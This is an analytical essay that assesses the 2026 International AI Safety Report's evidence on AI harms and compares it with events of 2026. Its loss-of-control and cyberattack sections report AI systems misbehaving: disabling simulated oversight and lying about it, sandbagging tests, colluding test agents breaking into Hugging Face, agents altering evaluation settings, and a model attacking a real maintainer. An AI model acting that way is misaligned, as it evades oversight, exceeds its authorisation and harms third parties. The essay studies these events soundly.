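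Those two reasons are good evidence that AI played some part, but not of how large that part was. The entry would read the same whether AI accounted for a thirtieth of the 32% rise or nearly all of it. The source of the 32% figure wrote only that the escalation "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI. Identity-based attacks can also include guessing passwords in bulk, which needs no persuasive message.

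The rise could even come from better detection. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks every year, and a security company detects 50% of them one year and 66% the next because it improved its software. Its count would rise by 32%, from 500 to 660, although the number of attacks stayed the same.

The increases are mostly larger in the row on stolen data and passwords. The volume of data taken by ten major families of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) rose by 92.7%. Ransomware and other destructive attacks rose by 87%, and attempts to steal login details by 23%. These figures measure different things, and a gang that copies one large archive can raise the volume of stolen data without attacking anyone new.

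The evidence about AI in this row consists of individual cases. One criminal relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude to build malware, Google found a program that called an AI model while running, and a ransomware group used a data-destroying script that an AI model had probably written. Bengio and colleagues judge AI's contribution to the trend to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, but they add that some of the attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without AI.

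Anyone who used the growth of these two threats to rank AI's role in them would therefore get the order backwards, since most of the larger increases are in the row where AI seems to matter less. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as whether phishing grew faster in languages that few attackers speak, where fluent machine-written text should help most. The table has no such comparison, so its last column is expert judgement.

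The sources behind it also have a stake in the subject. The edition marks industry-affiliated references with an asterisk, and every source in the row on stolen data has one. In the phishing row, the only source without an asterisk is a World Economic Forum publication that draws on a survey of 409 people. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report, though there may be no better source, since they see more attacks than anyone else.

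Threat reports from AI companies also may not show whether misuse is growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria may change. A company that reports twice as much misuse as the year before may only have improved its detection.

### Faked images and fraud

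When AI is used to make sexual images of people without their consent, the image is itself the harm, so there is little question about whether AI caused it. The 2026 edition lacks a reliable count of these cases. Its closest figure comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) said that someone had made such images of them. That figure leaves out people who don't know the images exist, and one survey can't show whether the problem is growing.

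Two other numbers in the same section could be mistaken for measures of prevalence. An estimated 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but the total number of deepfake videos is unknown. And 15% of British adults report having seen deepfake pornography, which is a better measure of the size of the audience than of the number of victims.

In fraud cases, a bank can see how much money left an account, but AI's part in the loss is harder to establish because criminals impersonated bosses and relatives long before they could clone a voice. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Cloning therefore plausibly helps criminals, but the study doesn't show how many victims a good mimic or a well-written email would have fooled anyway. Loss figures are also incomplete because victims are often too embarrassed to report the crime.

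The documented harms are enough to justify some measures, even without reliable counts. A government can ban the making of sexual images of people without their consent even if it doesn't know how common the practice is, but it would need to know that to find out whether the ban had worked.

### Cyberattacks and their net effect

There is strong evidence for the first links in cyber security. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The executive summary of the 2026 edition shortens this to 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", but that share can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Results also varied with the difficulty of the test. One system finished in the top 3% of a contest for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

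Evidence that AI is used in real attacks is also strong. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. When the edition went to press, its writers knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

That percentage alone is not enough to forecast the number of attacks. If AI does 80% of the work, the same gang could in principle run five times as many attacks, and at 90% ten times as many, but only if labour is all that limits it. The gang may also lack worthwhile targets or ways to collect the money, and the edition has no data showing that the number of attacks rose by anything like that much.

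Defenders use the same AI tools as attackers, but their successes are harder to observe. Google reported that its Big Sleep agent, which looks for security flaws, helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Usually, though, when an AI system finds a flaw and someone repairs it, nobody learns whether an attack would have followed. A count of attacks includes those AI made possible but not those it prevented. Such evidence can hardly show whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, so Bengio and colleagues leave the question open.

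### Biological weapons

The 2026 edition reports many signals of biological risk but no attack. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. One study rated 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to their general-purpose models because they were concerned that novices could misuse them.

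Evidence of uplift is mixed. Earlier trials found little or no effect, generally too small to be statistically significant, while Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found that the model helped substantially. A realistic trial could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often measure how much AI helps with harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some experts think the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials would still stop most novices.

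Much of the information about state programmes is classified, so a government might know of harmful use that no public assessment could include. Apart from secrecy, the lack of any recorded attack has at least three possible explanations, all of which would leave the same public record: the models may not help enough, the safeguards may be working, or very few people may be trying.

A short record without incidents reveals little about rare events. Suppose AI-assisted attacks would happen once every ten years on average. The chance of seeing none in the three years after ChatGPT's release would still be about 74%. Even at an average of one a year, it would be about 5%. A policymaker who waits for observed harms to accumulate is relying on a record that is still too short to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one.

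### Early-career employment

AI can affect jobs without anyone misusing it, so the chain looks a little different here. Instead of a test score, economists usually start from exposure, the extent to which AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job. In one study the Report cites, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed. Exposure measures only what is technically possible, so a worker can be highly exposed even if their employer has never bought an AI tool.

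The data on employment outcomes are better than those for most risks in the edition, but the findings are mixed. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. On one online platform for freelancers, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT appeared, while another study found that demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Employment fell among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, but held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations.

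These results are compatible. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce and their employment falls by 10%, total employment falls by 0.3%, which is easy to miss among the normal fluctuations of a national economy. A finding of no overall effect therefore doesn't rule out a serious effect on a small group.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the decline. The decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but interest rates were also rising quickly. Comparing young workers with older colleagues helps, since both groups worked in the same occupations under the same interest rates, but it doesn't settle the question. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which affects young people first whatever the reason for the savings. A British study compared firms instead and found that those highly exposed to AI had slowed their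 hiring, especially for junior posts, which makes AI a more likely explanation. However, most of these studies measure exposure rather than actual use, because data on which occupations have adopted AI are scarce.

The studies also count jobs without tracking what happens to people afterward. A graduate who isn't hired as a copywriter may be unemployed a year later or may have found better work, and only unemployment is clearly a harm.

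### Loss of control

The 2026 edition's evidence on loss of control is limited to behaviour in the laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Researchers have seen early forms of the first two. Models told to reach a goal no matter what have switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. Some models have scored worse than usual on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

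These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers set up the situations to bring it out, and the models typically failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. The edition assessed that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and that the evidence could not show whether the behaviour would become a real danger as models improved.

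Theory has a larger role here than in the other cases, though a small experiment has tested part of it. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one the researchers intended. Nobody was in danger, but the experiment confirmed that a mechanism theorists had worried about does occur. Any claim that it would matter in a far more capable system still rests on extrapolation.

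Because the harm might be irreparable, decisions about this risk have to rest on laboratory behaviour, theory and events that fall short of the full scenario.

### What a rising incident count measures

Incident databases should, in principle, supply the evidence of harm that laboratory tests can't. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports of events in which AI caused or might have caused harm. Bengio and colleagues reproduce its monthly count of events involving AI-generated content, which has risen significantly since 2021. They conclude that *reported* incidents are increasing and ask for more systematic measurement.

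That caution is justified, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain with the Monitor's own rising curve. A count of incidents combines three quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get reported.

A change in any of them changes the number of reported incidents. The number of people who use ChatGPT each week grew 3.5-fold in about a year, from 200 million to 700 million. Suppose that reported incidents involving it had risen 2.5-fold over the same period. If reporters were as likely as before to cover each case, total harm would have grown 2.5-fold, but harm per user would have fallen by 29%. If they had become twice as likely to cover each case, total harm would have grown by a quarter, and harm per user would have fallen by 64%. A victim support service needs to know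 the total harm, while a regulator who wants to know whether products are getting safer needs the harm per user.

Press attention can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, takes news stories submitted by volunteers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that public interest in AI produces more reports to this database just as AI use is growing. As AI becomes routine, individual incidents may attract less coverage. A database could therefore exaggerate the growth of harm for some years and understate it later.

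Many incidents never reach a database. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media get submitted to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. One submitter described looking for more articles on an incident until the articles added nothing new or time ran out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, reports that the databases over-represent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. A fraud in Jakarta that only an Indonesian newspaper covers is much less likely to be recorded than the same fraud in London.

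Another problem is that databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly seldom appear in them, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD Monitor and two other databases, gives growing emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as examples. One would expect such harms from the companion apps in the edition's section on human autonomy, so a lack of recorded incidents would offer little reassurance about them. On the other hand, one product can generate many incidents, and a database may list related events separately.

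People also disagree about what belongs in an AI incident database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds entries that count as AI incidents under some definitions but not others, and warns that reviewers differ in how they classify the same kind of harm.

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable the results can be. They estimated how many conversations with American users involved an AI system encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries concerned individual people. Others covered safety tests or large groups, and one drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users were affected. Most of the jump probably comes from new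 information of this kind, and very little from a change in how chatbots behaved.

They propose defining the question precisely, estimating harm and use separately for two periods, and comparing the growth rates. If harm grows faster than use, each use is becoming more dangerous. They treat the database count as a minimum, look for other sources to estimate the true figure, and decline to answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because a constant bias cancels out. For example, a database that captures 5% of incidents every year still gives the correct growth rate. But there's little reason to think the share of AI incidents captured stays constant, because press interest has changed so much since 2022.

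Current laws that require reporting will add little to the public record. Under the EU's rules, reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues describe the laws in California and New York as narrower. Those laws apply to a handful of developers, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and require no public disclosure.

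### Is a near miss a signal or a harm?

A near miss is an event that could have done damage but didn't. The International AI Safety Report is inconsistent about whether near misses count as incidents. Its glossary defines incident reporting to cover cases where a system failed or someone misused it in a potentially harmful way, which includes near misses. Its overview of risk governance practices limits incident reporting to cases where AI caused direct or indirect harm. The OECD Monitor counts hazards, or potential dangers, together with incidents, so its rising total includes events in which no one was hurt.

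If a harm is damage that has occurred, a near miss is a signal. It is much stronger evidence than a test score because it happened in real use, with the real safeguards in place. It can also show which safeguard failed and which held. If a hospital's chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose, a doctor passes it on, and a pharmacist catches it, the hospital learns that the chatbot makes such errors, that the doctor missed this one, and that the pharmacist's check is worth keeping.

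Whether an event counts as an early signal or an observed harm can also depend on the risk. In the summer of 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure. For those companies, this was a security breach and therefore a harm. For loss of control, which in the Report means that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all, it was at most a near miss. A database that allows only one label per event could not record both classifications.

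Near misses should also be counted separately, because a rise in reports can be a good sign. An organisation that encourages staff to report mistakes will record more of them than one that punishes staff for reporting, even if it makes fewer. Technical near misses are the least likely to come to light, because incident databases depend on press coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that news stories favour emotive events with measurable harm. An AI agent that evades a restriction without hurting anyone rarely makes the news.

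### Dobbe's objection from system safety

The chain from capability to harm begins with a model, but Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the 2025 edition, that safety can't be understood by starting there. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. In this tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, which includes the people who operate it, their instructions, the organisation around them and the setting in which they work. Testing a model by itself can therefore measure its reliability but not its safety.

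Dobbe gives two examples of how reliability differs from safety. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast for aviation may often be wrong without doing harm, because crews receive new measurements during the flight and pilots train for sudden changes.

The objection applies to some of the evidence in the 2026 edition. In one study, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions. The second study is closer to practice and confirms the evaluation gap, but both assess answers rather than patient outcomes. Two hospitals could use the same model with very different results if only one gives its doctors time to check the output, and no measurement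 of the model would reveal that difference.

Dobbe also criticised the 2025 edition's definitions, which described an AI system as models plus components such as filters and a user interface, with no people in it, and safety as avoiding harmful outputs. The 2026 edition partly addresses this, though its definition of a system still leaves out users. It defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and lists system safety analysis among the methods for assessing risk. It treats the danger from loss of control as depending partly on how critical the setting is and on what access and permissions people give the AI system. The risk management chapter also has a section on making society more resilient, based on the premise that risks arise from a model's interactions with people and institutions. Dobbe is among the edition's informal reviewers.

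Measuring models is still useful in practice, because a developer has to decide on a release before most of the settings in which people will use the model exist. Some dangers are also present in every setting. For example, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen can do so for every user. System safety, meanwhile, works best where an organisation wants to prevent accidents and can redesign its procedures, which is not the case when terrorists are building a weapon. Even then, some of the best protection lies outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, a safeguard that Dobbe's approach would lead one to look for but that a test of the model would not reveal.

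Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can analyse every setting where people might use such a system. For many safety-critical tasks, Dobbe recommends simpler models built for the purpose. This is sensible advice for a power grid, whose operator can choose what to install, but it's less help with the millions of people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, where no hospital or employer chooses the system for them.

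The objection is perhaps most useful for the last link in the chain. Asking whether AI caused a harm suggests that AI's share of the blame can be measured separately. In system safety, accidents often come from interactions between parts that each worked as intended, and investigators look for all the conditions that made an accident possible. For a wrong diagnosis, these might include the model's error, its confident tone, the doctor's load of forty patients and a manager's decision to remove the second opinion to save money. Each condition suggests a different remedy, and only the first two remedies involve changing the model.

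Incident records could support this kind of analysis if they described the setting as well as the event, but research based on them often lacks that information. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covered 1,331 incidents but did not code who provided or deployed the AI system, or what role other people played.

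## How the Report's readings compared with the events of 2026

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. A year later, readers can compare many of its statements with the events of 2026. The forecasts are the easiest to check because they include numbers and dates.

### Experts' forecasts in mathematics

FrontierMath is a test of several hundred mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI models. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance of models reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these forecasts from its expert panel in the summer of 2025, after giving the experts a best score of 19% as the baseline. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) print the exact question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts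 were forecasting the best score by 1 January 2028 and by 1 January 2031, so "by 2027" and "by 2030" mean by the end of those years.

Models passed both levels within about a year. The UN Panel reported a score of 88% in July 2026, from data that end in the spring. The writer Benjamin Todd gives 40% for the end of 2025 and 94% for September 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Models reached the median expert's forecast more than four years before its date, the end of 2030. About 23% of the experts had expected at least 90% by the end of 2030, so the score was within the range of opinion, but models reached it surprisingly early.

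The forecasts and the scores cover the same part of the test, Tiers 1–3, but not exactly the same problems. Bengio and colleagues mistakenly call the problems "undergraduate-level". According to Murphy and colleagues, only a quarter are near the level of a top undergraduate or an olympiad contestant. Half need graduate training, and the last quarter need an expert in the relevant specialism. The mistake makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were, since scoring 75% on undergraduate problems would be much easier. It doesn't change the result, because even if a model that scored 94% had made all its errors on the easiest quarter, it would have solved about 76% of that quarter, still above 75%.

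The problems have also changed. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five deleted problems in these tiers, leaving 295. In its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious.

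These errors make the 88% hard to interpret. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a model that always answered correctly would have scored only about 57% on the old version. So either Epoch AI rescored the models on the corrected problems, or many of the errors didn't affect the answers. Under the forecasting question's rules, if the problems change, the Institute is to have models tested on the original set where possible, so a model could lose marks for correct answers. In the worst case, a model that scores 94% on the new version could score about 51% on the old one, just short of the forecast for 2027. That is unlikely, but the official result in January 2028 may look odd.

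The 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, is for Tier 4, a separate set of 43 harder problems. The forecasts excluded Tier 4, so the 98% should not be confused with the scores above.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Policymakers could have known before the edition appeared that such forecasts tend to be too low. In September 2025 the Institute published a paper showing that experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated AI progress on three earlier tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that experts also underestimated progress in programming. The median expert expected models to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of its problems soon after the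 survey closed. Bengio and colleagues present the FrontierMath forecasts without mentioning this record. If they had included a sentence about it, readers would have known which way to adjust the forecasts.

Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and gives two reasons why this was too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%.

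The first of these problems affects the edition's projection of task length, which assumes a doubling every seven months. On 8 May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on tasks 3 hours and 6 minutes long. At the projected rate, task length would have grown from half an hour in late 2025 to that level around the middle of 2027, about a year after METR's result. In July, the UN Panel put the doubling time at four to seven months.

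Even forecasters who knew the recent data were cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the best published 80% reading was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the Mythos reading came within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. The same experts had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly since the previous summer, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity.

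Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. They run the project behind the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but their method is useful because it scores speed separately from direction. A forecast that gets the order of events right is much more useful than one that gets it wrong, even if events move at only three-quarters of the predicted speed.

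### Where 2026 falls among the OECD scenarios

Bengio and colleagues call all four OECD scenarios for 2030 plausible. Each comes with a description of AI systems in that year and a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much human help | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
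| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, as remote workers would | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

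The first two OECD scenarios for 2030 already fit badly with what has happened since 2025, though nobody can confirm any of the scenarios in 2026. In the stalling scenario, gains from existing methods hit fundamental limits after 2025. In the slowing scenario, progress is slower than in recent years and reasoning models generalise less well than developers had hoped. But task length and mathematics scores both rose faster than before. Although progress could still stall in 2027, it would stall at a higher level than the OECD describes.

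A rough calculation supports the third scenario. A month of work is about 167 hours, just under six doublings from the Mythos reading. At seven months per doubling, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in the autumn of 2029. At four months per doubling, they would do so in the spring of 2028. Both dates fall before the end of 2030, but the calculation extends the trend well beyond what anyone has measured.

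The year 2026 fits "progress continues" best overall, though in mathematics it looks more like "progress accelerates". That fourth scenario also requires systems that learn new skills as they work and robots that handle complex tasks in changing surroundings, and there is much less evidence for those. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in 2025, using its own three scenarios, the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slowest and 23% to the fastest. The events of 2026 count against the slowest scenario, at least for software and mathematics.

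### Five things AI could not do

The 2026 edition lists five tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot perform: carrying out multi-day projects independently, writing text that is almost never false, doing useful physical work such as housework, solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight or many linked steps of reasoning, and performing as well in languages with little online text as in English.

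The item on novel insight is out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The forecasting panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. The median date in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, was about 2054.

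A prize problem is a single case and might not be representative of ordinary research. First Proof (2026), which tests AI on mathematicians' own research questions, provides a broader check. In October it gave five systems ten problems whose known solutions took up at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymised answers. The best system solved nine problems, and each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36, while the best system, which was built around the same model, cost $1,888. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and found the writing generally weak. The one system based on an open-weight model solved no problems.

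The item on multi-day projects is harder to judge. Agents completed a multi-day project in the 88-hour search, but a mathematical proof has the advantage that a computer can check it. At 80% success, METR's figures for ordinary software tasks are much shorter than several days. The other three items were still current in July, when the UN Panel listed weaknesses in factual accuracy, in many languages and in physical tasks. It also listed complex or multi-step projects as a weakness. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its list is not an entirely independent check.

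### Cyberattacks

When the 2026 edition went to press, its writers knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That changed about five months after publication, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

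Someone could argue that the attack did not start with AI, because people had set up the agents and given them a hacking test. But no criminal chose the target, and the agents carried out the attack themselves. The evidence in the edition, such as the largely automated intrusion of November 2025, had pointed towards AI agents carrying out attacks. It was surprising that the attackers in July were a developer's own test agents, because the International AI Safety Report discusses cyberattacks under malicious use, where the attacker is a criminal or a state.

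More of what the edition had described happened in the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and the Centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported. That is a nearly eightfold rise in the daily rate, though nobody has established how many of the breaches involved AI, and a single attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports.

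Earlier in the autumn, an analysis of Epoch AI's data had instead described cyber incidents as flat since the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model (linked in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 8 October). Both findings may be right, because an analysis published in early October could include little of a rise that began in September. They may also cover different kinds of incident, since a national agency sees failed attempts, while public lists mostly contain successful attacks that someone has disclosed.

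The number of recorded software flaws is a less direct measure. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures Clubic reported, attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before.

Neither number measures how dangerous software has become. The count of recorded flaws mainly reflects how hard people and AI systems are looking for them. Many of the flaws had existed for years, and finding one is often the first step towards fixing it, but fixes can lag far behind. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

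The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the total doubled, so the number exploited also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 the year before to about 1,400 in 2026. The share may also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn. And it doesn't show how many victims each flaw had, which matters most for harm.

The edition's other main judgement on cyber risk was that nobody could tell whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. This is still unclear, since the increases in both flaws found and flaws exploited are what one would expect if AI helped both sides.

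### Loss of control

According to the executive summary of the 2026 edition, current systems "lack the capabilities to pose" loss-of-control risks but are improving in relevant areas. After July 2026, readers could defend or reject this assessment.

The defence relies on the edition's definition of loss of control, under which people have no clear path to regaining control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an OpenAI evaluation, and the company could study their actions and build a new test from them. OpenAI reports that in this test GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If a developer can measure such behaviour and train it away, people have a path to regaining control. The agents also seem to have been pursuing a good test result, a much narrower aim than escaping oversight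 permanently.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, sees the events of July as one of the warning signs that sceptics had asked for. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) starts from what many computer scientists expected twenty years ago, which was that clear signs would come before an AI takeover, such as agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, followed by solutions to famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson objects to people who respond to each sign by asking for a harder one. Waiting for a case that fully meets the edition's definition would be a bad plan in any event, because nobody would have a clear way to undo such a case.

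Other events that month also support the view that July was a warning. According to a statement by OpenAI that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and changed evaluation settings, interfering with how people checked on them. In a separate July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, found no resulting harm. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked about it separately.

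The edition's sentence still holds if it means that no AI system could permanently escape human control in 2026. It is weaker as a claim about capabilities, because some of the relevant abilities had appeared outside the laboratory within eight months of the evidence cut-off. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The UN Panel used stronger language than the edition even in a report dated the same month as the break-in. It wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking and that cases of agents violating instructions were accumulating.

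The signals in the edition, such as models that switched off simulated oversight, correctly indicated the direction of later events. Another signal, that models can recognise tests, makes OpenAI's 0% less reassuring. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so a lower score might reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may therefore have to decide how much warning such signals gave.

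### Employment

The 2026 edition found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Three studies from 2026 tested this in different countries, and their results partly conflict.

In the United States, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so the paper supports both halves of the edition's finding. An October study by the French central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring,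 according to a November report by Head Topics. Youth hiring had fallen in exposed jobs, but also in jobs with little exposure.

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Hiring changes before headcount does, and a fall within a small group barely changes the total. An early effect of AI would therefore look like the French result, in which hiring fell and headcount stayed stable.

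The Canadian study shows why a comparison group matters. If hiring of young people falls across all jobs, a researcher who looks only at jobs exposed to AI may blame AI for a decline caused by a weak economy. The American and French studies avoid this mistake by comparing exposed jobs with others, but they can't rule out that exposed occupations were declining for another reason, such as overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Canadian employers may also have adopted AI more slowly, or the effect there may be too small to find.

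The direction of the edition's finding holds for the United States and France but is uncertain for Canada. Nothing in these studies suggests that AI had reduced overall employment by late 2026. Todd counts this as a forecast most people got right.

### Direction, speed and delay

A statement in the edition can fail because events moved in the opposite direction, because they moved in the direction it described but faster or slower, or because its evidence was out of date by the time anyone read it. The table distinguishes these cases for the main statements.

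| Statement in the 2026 edition | Date of the evidence | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, 75% by 2030 | Summer 2025 | Right | Over four years too slow for the 2030 level |
| Tasks of several hours by 2027, at 80% success | 2025 | Right | About a year too slow |
| AI cannot solve problems that need novel insight | Before December 2025 | None given | Out of date by September 2026 |
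| No attack by AI from start to finish | Before December 2025 | Right, towards more automation | Out of date by July 2026 |
| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Before December 2025 | Right, towards more capability | Disputed since July 2026 |
| Unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more | Before December 2025 | None given | Still unclear |
| Weaker demand for some young workers, no overall effect | Before December 2025 | Right in two countries, unclear in Canada | Too early to tell |

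None of these statements was wrong about direction, but that is weak evidence of accuracy because several gave no direction at all. The four OECD scenarios range from stagnation to acceleration, so almost any year would have been consistent with one of them. The edition gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so the year's events could not prove them wrong.

The most common error was underestimating the speed of AI progress, and this error was larger for test results than for AI use. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That error was modest compared with the one for the FrontierMath benchmark. A policymaker who corrected every forecast in the edition by the same factor would therefore overestimate how quickly AI changes workplaces.

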